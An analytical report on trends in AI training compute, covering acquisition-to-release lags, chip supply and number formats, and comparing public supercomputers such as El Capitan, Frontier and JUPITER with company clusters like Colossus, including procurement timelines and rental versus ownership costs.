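Suppose the hardware that labs acquire grows 3-fold a year for four years, an 81-fold rise, and that training compute keeps pace with it. Over those four years, the lag from acquisition to release falls from 24 months to 12. The first model comes out two years after the start of the period and the last one year after its end, so the releases span three years. An 81-fold rise in three years is 4.3-fold a year. The formula gives the same answer, since L′ is −0.25 and 1.10 ÷ 0.75 = 1.46, the natural logarithm of 4.3.

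| Change in the lag over four years of acquisitions | Time between first and last release | Apparent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months shorter | 3 years | 4.3 |
| 6 months shorter | 3.5 years | 3.5 |
| No change | 4 years | 3.0 |
| 6 months longer | 4.5 years | 2.7 |
| 12 months longer | 5 years | 2.4 |

These figures are calculated from assumed lags, not measured. A shrinking lag could make growth of 3 times a year look like the 4.3 times a year in the published trend. But the effect can't last, because a two-year lag that shrinks by three months every year reaches zero after eight years.

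A change in the lag between buying hardware and releasing a model also affects measured growth less over longer periods. If the lag had shortened by a year since 2010, growth of 4.3 times a year by release date would be 3.9 times a year by acquisition date. If it had lengthened by a year, growth by acquisition date would be 4.7 times a year. For the growth of 5 times a year since 2020, the same changes would give 4.0 and 6.9.

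### Have lags changed?

The lag appears to have shrunk between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's estimated training compute is 45 times GPT-4's, and the growth rate between them depends on which date is used for each model.

| Date used | GPT-4 | Astra | Years between | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2023 | September 2026 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Training start (Astra's is unofficial) | May 2022 | January 2026 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
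| Hardware availability | August 2020 | March 2025 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The lag from hardware availability to model release fell from 31 months for GPT-4 to about 18 for Astra, close to the rate of change in the worked example. But Grok 4 came out 31 months after buyers could first get H100s, the same lag as GPT-4. Three models from two labs can't establish a trend, and Astra's release may have been unusually quick.

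The lag also seems to have changed little, because the largest company clusters and the speed that the largest runs needed grew at similar rates (3.0 and 3.4 times a year). If a change in the lag explained the whole difference between these rates, the lag would have shortened by about seven months from 2019 to 2025. The difference was not statistically significant, so the lag may not have changed at all.

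Data on how long chips stay in use suggest a change in the other direction. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 2.6 years for seven chips older than Nvidia's V100 and 3.9 years for five newer ones, so some developers now train frontier models on older designs than before. The typical lag could be unchanged, because the measure only uses the last model trained on each chip.

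The wait for chips is probably getting longer too. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. A lab that rents a few hundred chips hardly waits. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a very large site with its own power plant takes two to three. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year.

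The formula for lags also applies here. If the size of planned projects grows 2.2 times a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's stock of compute, tenfold growth takes 2.9 years and adds a year to the lead time. L′ is then 0.34, and finished projects grow only 1.8 times a year. Epoch AI expected this effect to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, so its growth has not slowed in this way so far. Some builders have been much faster than the estimates. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and the cloud company CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware, but had cut this to "within weeks" by late that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Saving two months makes each later cluster available two months earlier.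 If capacity triples each year, this raises capacity at any given date by about 20% but doesn't change the later growth rate.

The evidence is therefore mixed, and none of it shows lags falling steadily by three months a year across the industry. Changing lags are a poor explanation for the long-run growth rate, but they can easily distort a comparison of two models or a trend over three or four years.

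### Missing figures for the newest models

Gaps in recent data are a bigger problem for the growth rate since 2020. The list of 428 models has no Gemini model after February 2024, no Claude model after February 2025, and no GPT-5. Epoch AI also warns that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

A growth rate fitted over several years changes little when growth slows in the final year. Suppose models are spread evenly over six years and their compute grows 5 times a year. If the missing models make the last year's average appear to be half its true value, the fitted rate drops to about 4.5. If growth stops completely for the last year, the fitted rate is still 4.4, which is inside the 90% interval of 4 to 6 that Epoch AI reports. Over 16 years, halving the last year's figures would lower a fitted rate of 4.3 only to 4.2. An unchanged published rate is therefore weak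 evidence that growth hasn't slowed.

Models that held the record for training compute give a more recent picture, though a much noisier one.

| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Growth per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 |

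In 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3's training compute to GPT-4's release date. Fourfold annual growth gives 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold gives 3 × 10²⁵, and GPT-4 fell between the two. The same extrapolation from GPT-3 to September 2026 gives 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Astra is below this range.

Astra would reach the bottom of the range if its true compute were twice the estimate, which is quite possible. Reaching the top would take 100,000 Blackwell chips about 14 months in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, which is longer than the known dates allow for Astra's training. The range may also be a little high because it is projected from GPT-3, which was nearly three times as large as any earlier model on the list. Another lab could also have trained a larger model without disclosing it. Still, the compute used in the largest known run has grown closer to 3.6 times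 a year than 5 times a year since GPT-3, and most of the shortfall arose after Grok 4.

Estimates for a single model can also vary a lot. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ it gives elsewhere. Training compute grew by a factor of 3.9 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 using the higher figure, and 3.1 using the lower one. This is the main reason to fit a line through many models instead of comparing two.

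Missing small models have the opposite effect on the trend for all notable models. Epoch AI points out that as the frontier advances, models with less compute are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. Leaving them out raises the recent average and makes the trend line steeper. Nobody knows whether this effect outweighs that of the missing figures for the largest models.

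### Number formats

Part of the recorded growth comes from the move to formats with fewer bits, since every operation counts as one FLOP whatever its precision, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes about an 8-fold improvement over ten years, or 1.23 times a year, to lower-precision formats, in explaining why the power needed for training has grown more slowly than compute. If all of that improvement went into the FLOP count, recorded growth of 4.3 times a year would be about 3.5 without the change of formats. Halving the bits twice, from 32 to 8, would give only a 4-fold gain. The rest probably comes from the specialised matrix units that chip makers introduced along with the smaller formats.

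The shift to 8-bit training is still under way. Epoch AI expects 8-bit training to become standard around 2028 if past patterns hold (*Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, 2025). If the shift doubled recorded compute over five years, it would add about 15% a year to recorded growth during that period only. The first models to use a new format tend to be among the largest of their year, so the effect should appear in frontier trends before it appears in the trend for all notable models.

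Epoch AI could identify the number format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and the rest include many recent high-profile ones, so nobody can correct the trend model by model. The size of the effect at the frontier is a guess. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the largest models trained in 2024 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they used 16-bit numbers, and about twice as much if they used 8-bit.

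Whether to correct for number formats depends on the question. An 8-bit operation may be almost as useful for training as a 16-bit one, so someone studying how much compute went into a model can reasonably count them equally. But the uncorrected trend overstates how much the hardware grew when it is compared with the number of chips a lab bought.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also fitted a separate trend line to each of the factors that multiply to give training compute, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time.

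| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

Growth factors multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms. The logarithm of 1.69, for instance, is 41% of the sum of the three logarithms. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

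Multiplying the growth rates of the three components gives 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.17 times measured directly. The main reason is that developers disclose different figures, so each rate is based on a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27 times a year. Utilisation may also explain a little of the gap, since it rose about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models with an estimate.

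The measured growth in chip speed depends on the number format. Epoch AI finds that operations per second rose about 20% a year, not counting gains from matrix units and smaller formats. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds growth of 36% a year when every chip is measured in 16-bit.

GPT-4 and Astra fit the average poorly. Astra used about four times as many chips as GPT-4, each about eight times as fast in 16-bit, which together account for a 32-fold rise. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from a longer run or better utilisation. Faster chips therefore contributed 55% of the growth and more chips 36%. But each Blackwell chip of this kind contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Counting dies, Astra used eight times as many, each four times as fast, and the two shares swap. Counting dies instead of chips leaves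 the total growth unchanged but reverses whether hardware quantity or speed contributed more.

Training time is the component most likely to stop growing, since Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach the limit of about nine months around 2027. If training time stayed constant and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.17 to 2.7 times a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading runs over several sites. Longer runs also lengthen the lag between a cluster's opening and a model's release, so if runs stopped getting longer, one cause of changes in that lag would disappear.

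### The world's AI chips

The supply of AI chips limits how many developers can use in a training run. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), though its headline describes this as growth in total capacity. The more recent figure of 2.5 times a year since 2024 also measures capacity sold each quarter.

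Most of the gap between the trend that starts in 2022 and the one that starts in 2024 comes from 2023, which only the first includes. Sales grew about 6-fold that year. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter and 422,000 in the last.

A new chip generation can also distort the end of a trend. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations.

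Growth in the total stock of chips follows growth in sales with a delay. The table below shows an imaginary industry whose sales grow 6-fold in one year and 2.5-fold in each year after that.

| Year | Capacity sold | Growth in sales | Total capacity | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 22 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 59.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5 | 153.3 | 2.6 |

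After the boom, the total grows faster than sales for several years, because each year's sales are still large compared with everything sold before. The real figures for 2025 fit this pattern, since the stock tripled while new additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If sales stopped growing, the total would still rise, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Chips also take time to install after they are sold. The estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 assumes that this takes one quarter. If it took two, the estimate would fall to 12 million. As with models, a constant delay lowers the total on any date without changing its long-run growth rate.

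Compute for the largest training run can grow faster than the stock of chips because the stock is measured as a speed, in FLOP/s, while training compute is speed multiplied by time. If the stock triples each year and the largest runs get 1.4 times longer, their compute grows 4.2 times a year when they always use the same share of the world's chips. To grow 5 times a year, they would also have to increase that share by about 20% annually.

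The largest known runs have grown more slowly lately. The hardware for Astra was about 32 times as fast as GPT-4's, and their training started 3.7 years apart, so growth averaged a factor of 2.6 a year. OpenAI's total capacity grew faster than that, so the company has been putting a smaller share of its fleet into its largest run. It could reverse this for a while. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought labs could keep growing their largest runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of compute, even if total compute grew more slowly.

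A lab can also outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but that share can't rise forever. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their capacity could grow little faster than the chip makers' output allowed.

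## Government and university supercomputers compared with company clusters

As companies have bought more of the world's AI chips, governments and universities have fallen behind. The fastest AI supercomputer of 2019 was Summit, a US government machine. By March 2025 the fastest known public-sector system was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Pilz and colleagues put its speed at 22% of Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. The choice of date matters a great deal because a government decides how large a supercomputer to buy years before anyone can use it. The US government signed the contract for El Capitan in August 2019, five years before Colossus opened.

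### From budget to service

A company can order chips as soon as its managers approve the purchase, while a government first needs a budget from its legislature. The government then publishes a tender inviting suppliers to bid, and signs a contract with the winner. Delivery, acceptance tests and several years of service follow.

These steps can overlap. In *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018), the Department of Energy opened the tender for two American machines in April 2018, at $400 million to $600 million each, and warned that future amounts depended on Congress. Larzelere's *Exascale USA* (2018) reports that by the end of May, the spending committees of both houses had approved the next year's money and suppliers had submitted their proposals. The two machines became Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and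 El Capitan. Both are exascale systems, which can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations a second with 64-bit numbers.

A government supercomputer contract can fix a price and a speed before the chips exist. The Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) gives a planned speed of more than 1.5 exaflops (1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for El Capitan but names no processor. In December 2023, AMD launched the chip that El Capitan uses, and the first ones reached Livermore three months later. Delivery was therefore very quick measured from the hardware availability date but very slow measured from the contract date, more than four years earlier.

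The buyer also has to prepare the site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory finished modernising its computing facility for El Capitan in 2022, at a cost of just under $100 million. The supplier then has to show in acceptance tests that the machine runs an agreed set of programs. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) lists 13 such programs, in addition to small tests of single components. The programs cover subjects such as cosmology, fluid flow and the Earth's climate, and only one is a neural network.

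Tenders shape what the machines are good at in the same way. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) explains how the Jülich research centre chose the supplier of JUPITER, Europe's first exascale system. The centre ranked the bids mainly by how much of its scientific workload each proposed machine could complete over the machine's lifetime, with an allowance for electricity. It prepared 16 application benchmarks and dropped four before the procurement. Two of the remaining 12 were AI programs.

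A large laboratory repeats this process continuously. In insideHPC's *OLCF’s Doug Kothe on Pushing Frontier Across the Exascale Line* (2022), Doug Kothe of Oak Ridge described three systems "in flight at one time": one in operation, one being deployed and one still being planned.

### Three public machines and Colossus

The table gives the main dates for Frontier, El Capitan and JUPITER, with Colossus for comparison.

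| Stage | Frontier | El Capitan | JUPITER | Colossus, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | April 2018 | April 2018 | January 2023 | None known |
| Contract | May 2019 | August 2019 | September 2023 | Not public |
| Delivery of computing hardware | August to October 2021 | March to May 2024 | During 2024 and 2025 | Mid-2024 |
| First major result | Speed record, May 2022 | Acceptance, October 2024 | First Top500 entry, June 2025 | Online, September 2024 |
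| Start of full service | April 2023 | March 2025, for classified work | After the inauguration in September 2025 | September 2024 |
| Tender to service | 60 months | 83 months | At least 32 months | About 4 months of building |

Frontier came closest to its planned schedule. The Department of Energy (2019) expected delivery in 2021, and Nextgov's *Researchers to Harness America's First Exascale Supercomputer in Summer 2022* (2021) reported that the last parts had arrived by the end of October 2021. Full service was due on 1 January 2023. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Exascale blastoff*, it began in April 2023, after eight teams of early users had helped find and fix software problems.

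El Capitan's contract set delivery for late 2022, but the last compute blade (a tray of processors) arrived in May 2024. JUPITER slipped by about a year from the 2024 launch expected in Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe’s Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023). In December 2025, Herten and colleagues wrote that JUPITER's first selected projects were still preparing for their production runs.

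The longest delay was at Argonne National Laboratory. AnandTech's *The Aurora Supercomputer Is Installed* (2023) recounts that Intel and Argonne unveiled Aurora in 2015 as a machine planned for 2018, with less than a fifth of an exaflop of computing power. Intel then abandoned the processor it had planned to use, and the two renegotiated for an exascale machine by 2021. Manufacturing problems also delayed the replacement chip. Argonne installed the hardware in June 2023 and opened Aurora to researchers in January 2025, seven years after the original date.

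xAI was much faster. The figure of 122 days for the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, comes from a post by Elon Musk that Fortune (2024) quoted, which counted "from start to finish". xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* adds that it doubled the cluster in another 92 days, and that others had told the company to expect a build time of 24 months.

Comparing those 122 days with El Capitan's 83 months would be unfair, because Musk didn't define the start and the count probably leaves out planning and chip negotiations. The fairest comparison starts when the hardware arrives. Nvidia says that training on Colossus started 19 days after the first rack arrived. At Livermore, administrators got access to El Capitan in June 2024, about three months after the first deliveries, and acceptance took until October. Frontier set its speed record about nine months after first delivery and entered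 full service after 20 months. xAI only had to satisfy itself and could start work on part of the cluster while it installed the rest, whereas Oak Ridge had to make a new design work for hundreds of outside research groups.

A public buyer can go faster when it orders a smaller machine with established chips. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* describes how Isambard-AI went from government funding in late 2023 to ordinary users in August 2025, a process that usually takes three to five years. The university put the machine in prefabricated modules instead of a new building. Even so, the original plan was to have the full system in production by the end of 2024. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, less than 3% of the 200,000 in Colossus.

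### Which date to match

A public machine can look ahead of industry or far behind it, depending on when in its life it is compared. The table compares the 16-bit speed of Frontier and El Capitan with that of another leading system at several dates. The table is based on a six-year service life, the period covered by JUPITER's budget according to ITdaily's *European Jupiter Supercomputer Inaugurated with Exascale Performance*.

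| Public machine and date | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier, contract (May 2019) | Summit, then the fastest known | 4.2 times |
| Frontier, speed record (May 2022) | The cluster that OpenAI used for GPT-4 | 1.8 times |
| Frontier, mid-life (April 2026) | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 0.02 times |
| El Capitan, contract (August 2019) | Summit | 13 times |
| El Capitan, acceptance (October 2024) | Colossus, 100,000 chips | 0.44 times |
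| El Capitan, classified service (March 2025) | Colossus, 200,000 chips | 0.22 times |
| El Capitan, mid-life (March 2028) | Cedar Rapids, if built as projected | 0.01 times |

Both machines look very ambitious when judged at the contract date. No company cluster in the dataset was faster than Summit in 2019, so El Capitan was planned to be at least 13 times as fast as any known company cluster at the time. But this comparison favors the public buyer because it sets a future machine against existing ones.

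The first operational date is a fairer basis for judging what a government got for its money, but El Capitan's standing changed within a few months. In June 2024, a month after Livermore received the last blade, the fastest system known to Pilz and colleagues was a Meta cluster about 56% as fast as El Capitan. El Capitan would have held the record if it had opened then. xAI opened Colossus that September and doubled it before Livermore moved El Capitan to classified work. The widely quoted 22% is correct for March 2025, but much of that gap developed in half a year.

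For a researcher who wants to use a public machine, the middle of its life is the most informative date for comparing it with company clusters. The speed of the leading company cluster grows about 2.7-fold a year, so a public machine that matches the leader on opening day has a twentieth of the new leader's speed three years later. Frontier fell behind even faster. Individual company clusters also fall behind, and the original Colossus site now has about a quarter of the capacity of Colossus 2. But companies open new clusters all the time, while Oak Ridge went four years between Summit and Frontier.

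### Growth rates and shares

From 2019 to March 2025, the speed of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (90% interval 2.5 to 2.9), while the speed of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (1.6 to 2.2). Pilz and colleagues find the difference statistically significant (p = 0.022).

Dividing 2.7 by 1.9 gives the rate at which the best public system fell behind the best company one. It lost about 30% of its relative speed each year, or a factor of about eight over six years. Projecting back from El Capitan's 22%, we find that the best public system of early 2019 should have been nearly twice as fast as the best company one. This agrees with the dataset, in which public systems started out ahead.

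Epoch AI finds that total capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year for public clusters and 2.7 for private ones. Companies owned about 40% of the recorded capacity in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to between 15 and 20%, and joint public-private systems made up the remainder.

Public buyers fell behind mainly because they spent less. El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government projects in the dataset, cost about $600 million each, against an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's speed for about 9% of its price. Some of this advantage comes from discounts, since national laboratories reportedly pay much less per chip than companies do, and the cost estimate for Colossus could be wrong by a factor of three. Still, these figures are not evidence that governments buy inefficiently. They buy one large machine every few years,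 while a big technology company may build dozens of clusters.

### How far to trust the shares

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI cluster capacity, and it covers public systems better because governments announce their supercomputers and companies often don't. The recorded shares therefore probably understate companies' lead. If the dataset included three-quarters of public capacity but only 15% of company capacity, a recorded public share of 15% and company share of 80% would correspond to true shares of about 4% and 96%, excluding joint systems.

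Estimates based on chip sales support the lower public share. El Capitan equals about 44,000 H100s, less than 0.3% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were in operation at the end of 2025. To own 15% of that total, public bodies would need about 55 El Capitans. China's state-backed data centres are hard to count, but no known set of public systems comes close to that. Epoch AI finds that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

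First operational dates add a smaller error, since they are often a few weeks or months late.

The shares also reflect who owns the machines rather than who uses them. A university group that rents chips from Amazon uses private capacity, and a start-up with time on Isambard-AI uses public capacity. Epoch AI's list of clusters also includes a planned one-gigawatt campus in France, classed as both public and private, with the French AI company Mistral as the user. Completing several such sites could sharply increase the capacity with some public ownership without giving academic researchers any more computing time.

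### What the public machines could have trained

For several years, governments owned enough computing power to match the largest training runs. The table pairs three OpenAI models with the leading American public supercomputer of the time and shows how long training each model would take on the whole machine, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and the usual 40% utilisation.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Public machine | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Time needed |
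|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Summit | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | About 3 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | Frontier | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | About 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | El Capitan | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | About 20 months |

(A footnote in the paper by Pilz and colleagues gives Summit ten times this speed, but that is a misprint. Its 27,648 V100s at 125 trillion operations a second each come to 3.46 × 10¹⁸.)

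Summit opened about two years before GPT-3 came out, so its users could in principle have trained a model of that size first. Frontier set its speed record in May 2022, about when GPT-4's training began, and was nearly twice as fast as OpenAI's cluster. But it didn't open fully until April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. By the time of Astra, even all of El Capitan would have been too slow, because the run would have taken 20 months, more than twice the nine-month limit.

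The calculation favours Frontier and El Capitan because both use AMD chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis test that found AMD's MI300X less useful for large-scale training than Nvidia's H100, despite its higher peak speed. At 20% utilisation, Frontier would have needed 12 weeks for GPT-4's training compute. Training in 8-bit, however, could have cut El Capitan's time for Astra to about ten months. The estimate of Astra's compute could be wrong by a factor of two or three, which would change that row in proportion.

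### Why the capacity went to other work

Public supercomputers divide their time among many projects. Frontier opened with more than 1,200 users and more than 160 research problems. If 160 projects shared a year equally, each would get the equivalent of about 2.3 days on the whole machine. At that rate, a project would take about 19 years to reach GPT-4's training compute. The laboratory could have given one team the whole machine for the six weeks needed, but every other project would have had to stop during that time.

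El Capitan isn't available for open research, since its main purpose is to maintain the US nuclear weapons stockpile. An AI company has no comparable obligations for its largest cluster, although it has to divide the cluster's time between users and experiments.

The machines were also designed mainly for simulations, such as those of the climate or a nuclear explosion. These usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, while neural networks can be trained with much less precise arithmetic. Chips that are good at 64-bit work can often train neural networks too, but the laboratories chose the interconnects, storage and software mainly for simulation.

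The public sector also had few teams that could train a frontier model, which requires preparing trillions of words of text, keeping thousands of chips working together and recovering from frequent failures. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the academic share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Before GPT-3, there was also little evidence that a run of this size would be worthwhile. A proposal to use even three days of Summit for predicting text might have looked weak beside an established physics project.

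Some teams trained large language models on public machines. The best-known example is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They used 384 A100s for about three and a half months. The run took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the counting formula, slightly more than GPT-3's two years earlier. Those 384 chips had about 3.5% of Summit's peak speed, so the team used a small share of a machine for months instead of a whole machine for a few days.

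Mistral may have done the same at a larger scale. Pilz and colleagues list Mistral Large among the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025, and write that Mistral "likely used Leonardo", a European public supercomputer in Italy. Without confirmation from Mistral, this is only plausible.

### Why the Top500 ranking misleads

The Top500, the best-known list of supercomputers, gives almost the opposite picture of who leads. The top four machines in November 2025 were all public, with El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora ahead of JUPITER.

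One reason is that owners enter the list voluntarily. To get a score, they have to run LINPACK, a benchmark that solves a very large set of linear equations. This takes up the machine and its engineers, which a company would rather use for training or for paying customers. Companies may also not want rivals to know the size of their clusters. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions.

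JUPITER's score gives a rough idea of what Colossus would score. JUPITER reached 1.0 exaflops with about 22,900 Nvidia chips, which is about 44 trillion 64-bit operations a second per chip. Colossus has 200,000 chips of the same generation. At the same rate per chip, it would score about 8.7 exaflops, five times El Capitan's 1.7. Colossus would probably lose some efficiency at that size, but its score could fall by more than three-quarters and still exceed El Capitan's.

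LINPACK also measures 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses lower-precision numbers. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores (5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s), but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers because Fugaku has no GPUs. Pilz and colleagues also cite slower growth for the top machine on the TOP500 list (1.45 times a year from 1994 to 2023) than for the leading AI supercomputers (2.5 times a year since 2019).

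Owners of public machines now often quote an "AI performance" figure, which can mislead in the other direction. JUPITER has three headline speeds:

| Measure | JUPITER's speed, exaflops |
|---|---|
| LINPACK, 64-bit | 1 |
| 8-bit peak | More than 40 |
| 8-bit peak with sparse matrices | Up to 80 |

The last figure comes from *JUPITER* (2025), an announcement by EuroHPC JU, the European body that co-owns supercomputers with member states. It applies only if the chip can skip half of the multiplications because the numbers involved are zero, and developers rarely train large models this way. In 16-bit arithmetic, JUPITER is roughly 10 to 12% as fast as Colossus, which runs at about 200 exaflops. Comparing JUPITER's 80 exaflops with that 16-bit speed would wrongly suggest 40%.

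### New public systems up to late 2026

Governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a count by the American think tank CNAS. An announcement can precede a working machine by many years, as happened with Aurora, so the table separates announced machines from working ones.

| System | Latest dated stage | Approximate size |
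|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | In classified service since March 2025 | 44,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aurora, US | Open to researchers since January 2025 | More than 60,000 Intel GPUs |
| JUPITER, Germany | Inaugurated September 2025 | 20,000 to 24,000 H100-equivalents |
| Isambard-AI, UK | In service since August 2025 | 5,400 H100-equivalents |
| Alice Recoque, France | Contract signed November 2025 | At least 1 exaflop, 64-bit |
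| Solstice, US | Announced October 2025 | 100,000 Blackwell chips |
| UK AI Research Resource | Target for 2030 | 420 "AI exaflops" |

JUPITER is given as a range because its size can be measured by chip count or by speed. The machine has about 24,000 chips of the H100's generation, but its stated 8-bit speed equals that of only about 20,000 H100s. Its second part, built around European processors, was still missing at the inauguration because those processors were late.

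The contract for Alice Recoque (EuroHPC JU, *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer*, 2025) is with the same supplier as JUPITER's. If Alice Recoque takes as long as JUPITER did to get from contract to inauguration, it will open around the end of 2027. Its promised exaflop is a poor guide to how fast it will train AI models.

TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know* quotes a British government plan for 420 AI exaflops by 2030. Isambard-AI's stated AI performance is just over 21 AI exaflops, so the plan amounts to about 20 Isambards. If the government counts both figures in the same way, that is roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, about half of Colossus's capacity in early 2025.

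Solstice would change the comparison more than any of the others. The US Department of Energy plans to build it at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle, and its 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would match the hardware that OpenAI is known to have used for Astra. But the plan dates from 2025, and Solstice adds nothing to the capacity researchers could use in 2026.

The government and university supercomputers now operating are small compared with company clusters, though they would have been large in 2022. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, JUPITER could do the computation used to train GPT-4 in about a month, and Isambard-AI could do it in just under four months. Colossus 2, a company cluster with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, has 25 times the capacity of El Capitan.

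Governments are also giving companies more access to public supercomputers. Britain gives start-ups backed by its £500 million Sovereign AI fund dedicated access to Isambard-AI, and Europe is setting up 13 "AI factories" to help small companies use its machines. This may lead to more AI models being trained on public computers, but it leaves less computing time for academic science.

### Can researchers rent from companies instead?

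People often respond to worries about the gap by saying that researchers can rent company chips instead of owning a supercomputer. Renting solves the problem of aging hardware, because a university with funding could use current chips within weeks instead of waiting three to five years for a public machine that will be outdated halfway through its life.

Price makes the comparison difficult, so the table shows what each run's compute would cost on H100s rented at $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 average for completed rentals. This assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation.

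| Compute equal to | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 220,000 | $0.6 million |
| GPT-4 | 15 million | $41 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 660 million | $1.8 billion |

A good research grant could pay for a run the size of GPT-3, while a run the size of GPT-4 would need a national programme. Pilz and colleagues note that academics often can't afford to rent more than a few thousand chips, even for short periods. These comparisons leave out failed runs and experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

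For steady use, owning is much cheaper than renting. JUPITER's total budget is about €500 million, including six years of operation. EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) gives a price of €273 million for the machine, including installation and maintenance. With about 23,500 chips running for six years, the full budget works out to roughly €0.40 per chip-hour. If the chips are idle a quarter of the time, each hour of use costs about €0.54, which is still a fraction of the market rent. Europe also agreed on JUPITER's price in 2023, so its users were protected when rents rose in 2026.

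Renting cloud time suits a short project that needs new chips immediately, while a public machine suits hundreds of groups that each need a modest amount of time every year. Many governments could sensibly do both, for instance by paying for cloud time while a new machine is under construction.

At present budgets, neither option gives public researchers the resources of a frontier lab. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. At the October rental rate, one run on the scale of Astra would cost three times as much as the contract for El Capitan, and the researchers would own no hardware afterward.
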